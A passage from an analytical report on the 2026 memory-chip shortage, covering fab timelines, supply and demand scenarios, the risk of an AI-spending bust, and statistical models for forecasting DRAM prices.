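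Memory sellers also gain when people believe the shortage will last, because worried buyers sign longer contracts at higher prices. SK hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of its October call. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, warned in November that soon "even money can't buy goods" and that supply wouldn't match demand before the second half of 2028. Herbst reports that Team Group's gross margin had just risen from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter.

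The forecasts also aren't independent of one another. Samsung based its outlook for 2028 on the views of market research firms, according to 권, and those firms get much of their information from memory makers.

The money customers have put down is better evidence. Micron's customers have made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits, so they clearly expect to need the memory. But this is only about 21% of the roughly $150 billion of future sales that Micron has under contract. If the market price fell to half the contract price, a customer that owed $100 could buy the same memory elsewhere for $50 and save $29 even after losing a $21 deposit. The contract would still oblige it to pay, but Micron would probably rather renegotiate than sue its largest customers.

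### When will the new factories open?

| Factory | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, South Korea | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first fab | Production increasing from 2027 |
| Samsung P5, South Korea | Around 2028 |
| Micron, Japan (DRAM) and Singapore (flash) | First output in the second half of 2028 |
| Micron ID2, Idaho | First wafers in late 2028 |
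| Micron, New York | First wafers in 2030 |

The dates for Yongin and P5 are the least certain. SK hynix included Yongin in its 2027 spending plans but didn't say when the fab would ship products. The P5 date comes from *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which Claude compiled from news reports.

Micron says a new fab usually takes several quarters after its first wafers to reach significant output, so ID1 will hardly affect prices before 2028. Samsung told analysts on a July call that it saw little chance of a large increase in supply before 2028, according to 华尔街见闻.

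High prices can speed up construction a little. In September 2025, Micron expected ID1's first wafers in the second half of 2027, but it has since moved that up to mid-2027.

SK hynix is trying to avoid overbuilding. It will put up the shells of its new fabs early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. This could prevent a glut if its rivals did the same. But a finished shell lets a company add capacity much faster, and each maker will be tempted to add it while margins are above 80%.

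Supply is growing even before the new fabs open, because makers are moving existing fabs to newer processes. Micron expects the industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s in 2026 and in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028. The 2026 figure suggests that Counterpoint's 4% growth figure covers one quarter rather than a year. If shipments grew 25% over the year, the average price rose about 3.8-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

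The supply of ordinary DRAM will grow more slowly than total DRAM supply. If all DRAM bits grow 22% in 2027 and HBM's share rises from 9% to 13%, as TrendForce expects, ordinary DRAM grows about 17%. Samsung expects the next two HBM generations to limit supply further because their dies are larger and need more layers of metal wiring.

### Will that be enough to bring prices down?

How long memory stays expensive depends on how fast demand grows, and small differences in growth have a large effect on prices. The fall in phone and PC shipments suggested that doubling the price of memory reduces demand by only about 10%. If supply grows 22% in a year while demand, at unchanged prices, grows 10%, makers have 11% more memory than buyers want at the old price. To sell it all, they have to cut the price by about half.

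| Yearly growth in demand at unchanged prices | Yearly change in price | Time from $15.20 to $2 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73% | 1.5 years |
| 10% | −49% | 3 years |
| 15% | −32% | 5 years |
| 20% | −10% | 19 years |
| 30% | +52% | Never |

This is a crude model. Demand probably responds more strongly over several years, as companies redesign products to use less or more memory. Long-term agreements also slow price changes. Still, the model explains how well-informed people can disagree so much, because demand growth of 10% a year leads to a crash and 20% leads to a long plateau.

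The same sensitivity makes China's CXMT important. It had 9.5% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures that Hetzscholdt cites. If it has a similar share of bits and increases its output by half, world supply would grow by about 5% and prices would fall by roughly a quarter. CXMT sells mostly in China, but every Chinese customer it gains leaves more Korean and American memory for everyone else. There's no firm public timetable for its expansion, so it could bring prices down earlier than the big three's fab dates suggest.

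The evidence that memory will stay scarce is strongest for 2027. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast in July that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027, even though all three big makers were adding capacity. TechInsights argues that high prices no longer reduce demand much, because most PCs and phones already ship with the least memory users will accept, and less memory would limit what AI servers can do.

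According to 董, SK hynix also expects some customers to use HBM stacks of 8 dies instead of 12 so that they can build more accelerators. The same number of dies makes 1.5 times as many 8-die stacks. Customers would have little reason to switch if HBM were easy to buy.

The claim that memory will stay scarce until 2030 is much harder to defend. Patel and colleagues found that earlier memory booms usually turned into busts within one or two years. They expect this boom to be larger and last longer, partly because DRAM's physical limits make it harder to get more bits from existing fabs. But that is an argument for a later bust, and memory makers are now building the new fabs that earlier booms also needed.

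Investment is still modest compared with revenue. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and expects $61.5 billion of revenue in the first quarter alone. If the second quarter is similar, investment will be about a fifth of revenue. In the 1990s boom, capital spending across the chip industry at one point exceeded 30% of production. But this comparison makes Micron's investment look smaller than it is, because today's high memory prices inflate its revenue without changing how much construction $25 billion pays for.

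Both sides may be partly right. If Shim and colleagues are right about the plateau in cost per bit, DRAM prices could fall far below their 2026 level and then hardly fall further.

### What if AI companies cut their spending?

Memory makers now depend heavily on data centres. Micron's two data-centre units brought in 63% of its revenue in the quarter to early September 2026 ($34.3 billion of $54.2 billion). If data centres use a similar share of all memory, a 30% cut in their purchases would reduce total demand by 19%. In the same simple model, the price would have to fall by 75%. Take-or-pay agreements would reduce the effect for a while.

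Matsuoka's crash scenario starts with the demand for tokens. Under announced plans, AI capacity grows 2.6-fold by 2029. If the memory traffic needed per token falls by 30% a year, a token in 2029 will need only 34% as much as in 2026. Keeping the new capacity busy would then take 7.6 times as many tokens (2.6 ÷ 0.34), so demand would have to nearly double each year. If traffic per token falls by only 15% a year, demand needs to grow only about 1.6-fold a year, so better software makes a glut more likely.

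Matsuoka's figure for capacity looks too low. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, and with Matsuoka's 30% efficiency gain, token demand would have to grow 3.7-fold a year to keep up. Demand may well grow that fast for a while because agents use so many tokens, but the margin for slower growth is smaller than Matsuoka's calculation suggests.

Matsuoka thinks the turning point may already have come. In the second quarter of 2026, companies began trying to use fewer tokens after encouraging employees to use more. Matsuoka cautions that confirming a change would take two more quarters of data, and treats a peak in bandwidth demand around 2028 as a serious possibility, not a prediction.

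Current spending plans don't suggest a crash. SK hynix cites a forecast that the big cloud companies will increase capital spending by more than 60% in 2027. But they can revise their plans much faster than a memory maker can stop building a fab. Investors have also become less confident. In October, SK hynix's flash subsidiary Solidigm dropped its plan to go public because of volatile markets and falling chip shares.

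A cut in 2028 would do the most damage, because the new fabs would start producing just as orders fell.

### How long would a return to old prices take?

If the 2024 price of $3 per gigabyte had fallen 15% a year, DRAM would have cost about $2 by late 2026, which is $0.25 per gigabit. The time needed to get there from Counterpoint's average of $1.90 per gigabit ($15.20 per gigabyte) is

years = ln(1.90 ÷ 0.25) ÷ −ln(1 − yearly fall)

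| Yearly fall | Years to the 2024 price ($3) | Years to $2 | Years to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, the average after 2010 | 10 | 12.5 | Never |
| 36%, the long-run average | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 60%, as in the worst past bust | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The last column is for a trend that keeps falling 15% a year while the market catches up. If market prices also fall 15% a year, they never catch up.

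When the average price reaches $2 also depends on when it starts falling. TrendForce's forecasts imply an average price of about $20 by the end of 2027. From there, it would reach $2 in mid-2030 if it fell 60% a year, in early 2033 at 36%, and in 2042 at 15%.

The 60% row assumes that prices fall 60% two years in a row, which didn't happen in earlier busts. A single 60% fall would bring DRAM from $15.20 to about $6, still twice its 2024 price. But prices have further to fall this time before they reach cost. A maker with a gross margin of 60%, which is plausible for the leading makers in the 1990s boom, would be selling at cost after a 60% fall.

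Micron's gross margin was 87% in the quarter to September 2026. If DRAM earned about the same margin as its other products, a gigabyte selling for $15.20 cost roughly $2 to make. Prices could therefore return to $2 without any technical progress, but only in a glut severe enough to wipe out the makers' gross profit, as in early 2023. At a gross margin of 40%, the same gigabyte would sell for $3.30. A forecast of $3 to $4 for normal prices around 2030 seems more sensible than $2.

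### How can a forecaster model the price?

The standard statistical model for technology costs is a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested it on historical data for 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* Each year, the logarithm of the price changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock:

ln(next year's price) = ln(this year's price) + μ + shock

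If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* years of data, the standard deviation of the forecast error after *τ* years is

*K* · √(*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The error grows for two reasons. Each year's shock moves the price permanently, so the shocks accumulate, which gives the *τ* term. The forecaster's estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which gives the *τ*² ÷ *m* term.

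This model suits a technology whose costs fall gradually as engineers improve it, but it handles a shortage poorly because it takes the 2026 price as a normal baseline and projects the usual slow decline from there.

A mean-reverting model assumes instead that prices tend to return to a normal level. The table compares the two models, starting from $15.20. Both use shocks with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a typical shock raises the price by about half or lowers it by about a third. The random walk has a drift of −15% a year, estimated from 20 years of data. In the mean-reverting model, the normal price is $3, and half the gap to it, measured in logarithms, closes every two years. These settings are illustrative.

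| Third quarter | Random walk: median and 80% range | Mean reversion: median and 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $12.90 ($7.60–$21.80) | $9.50 ($5.70–$15.80) |
| 2028 | $11.00 ($5.10–$23.50) | $6.80 ($3.60–$12.70) |
| 2030 | $7.90 ($2.60–$24.40) | $4.50 ($2.20–$9.10) |

Old shocks fade in the mean-reverting model, so its forecast range soon stops growing, while the random walk's keeps widening. This is an advantage for forecasting memory prices, which have a floor near production cost and a ceiling that falls when new fabs open.

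But both models expect prices to drop within a year, when TrendForce expects a rise of about 30%. Neither one includes the fact that no large new fab will be producing much by then. A forecaster can include it by using market forecasts until the end of 2027 and separate scenarios after that. Here the price starts at $20 at the end of 2027:

| Scenario | Assumed path | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
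| Normal cycle | Halves in 2028 and 2029, then falls 15% | $10 | $4.25 |
| Lasting scarcity | Flat until the end of 2029, then falls 15% | $20 | $17 |
| AI bust | Falls 75% in 2028 and 50% in 2029, then flat | $5 | $2.50 |

With weights of 45% for the normal cycle, 30% for scarcity and Matsuoka's 25% for a bust, the average price at the end of 2030 is about $7.60. None of the scenarios produces a price near that, so it's better to run a compute forecast once for each scenario than once with the average. Each run also needs its own spending assumption. Memory falls to $2.50 in the bust because AI companies are buying less, so that price is inconsistent with rapid growth in AI budgets.

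### What would show which view is right?

| Indicator | Normal cycle | Lasting scarcity | AI bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' spending plans for 2028 | Still growing | Growing faster than memory supply | Cut |
| Dates of new fabs | On time or early | Late, or cleanrooms left empty | On time, then postponed |
| Makers' stocks | Rise gradually from 2028 | Stay at a few weeks | Jump within a quarter or two |
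| Spot price | Drifts below contract price | Stays above it | Drops far below it |
| Long-term agreements | New ones have lower minimum prices | Customers extend them at higher prices | Customers ask to delay or cancel |

Spot prices give the earliest warning but also the most false alarms. They were already slipping in late 2026, yet Chen said Team Group was paying 30–50% more on the spot market than under its contracts. While that gap lasts, a small fall in spot prices is weak evidence of what large buyers will pay. TrendForce also publishes a "sufficiency ratio", which is negative when supply falls short of demand. A steady rise towards zero would be evidence for the normal cycle, especially if cloud companies were still increasing their orders.

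Cloud spending is the best way to tell a normal cycle from an AI bust, since memory prices and inventories could look similar in both. Fab schedules help distinguish a normal cycle from lasting scarcity, but only if the fabs then produce the expected output. If ID1 and Yongin are shipping large volumes by mid-2028 and memory makers still hold only a few weeks of inventory, SK hynix's forecast of a shortage until 2030 will look much more believable.

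Micron's prediction can be tested sooner. The company expects a gross margin of about 86% in the quarter ending in early December 2026 and says this will be the lowest of its fiscal year, which ends around September 2027. If its margin falls below that level before the fiscal year ends, the market will have turned earlier than in even TrendForce's weaker scenario.
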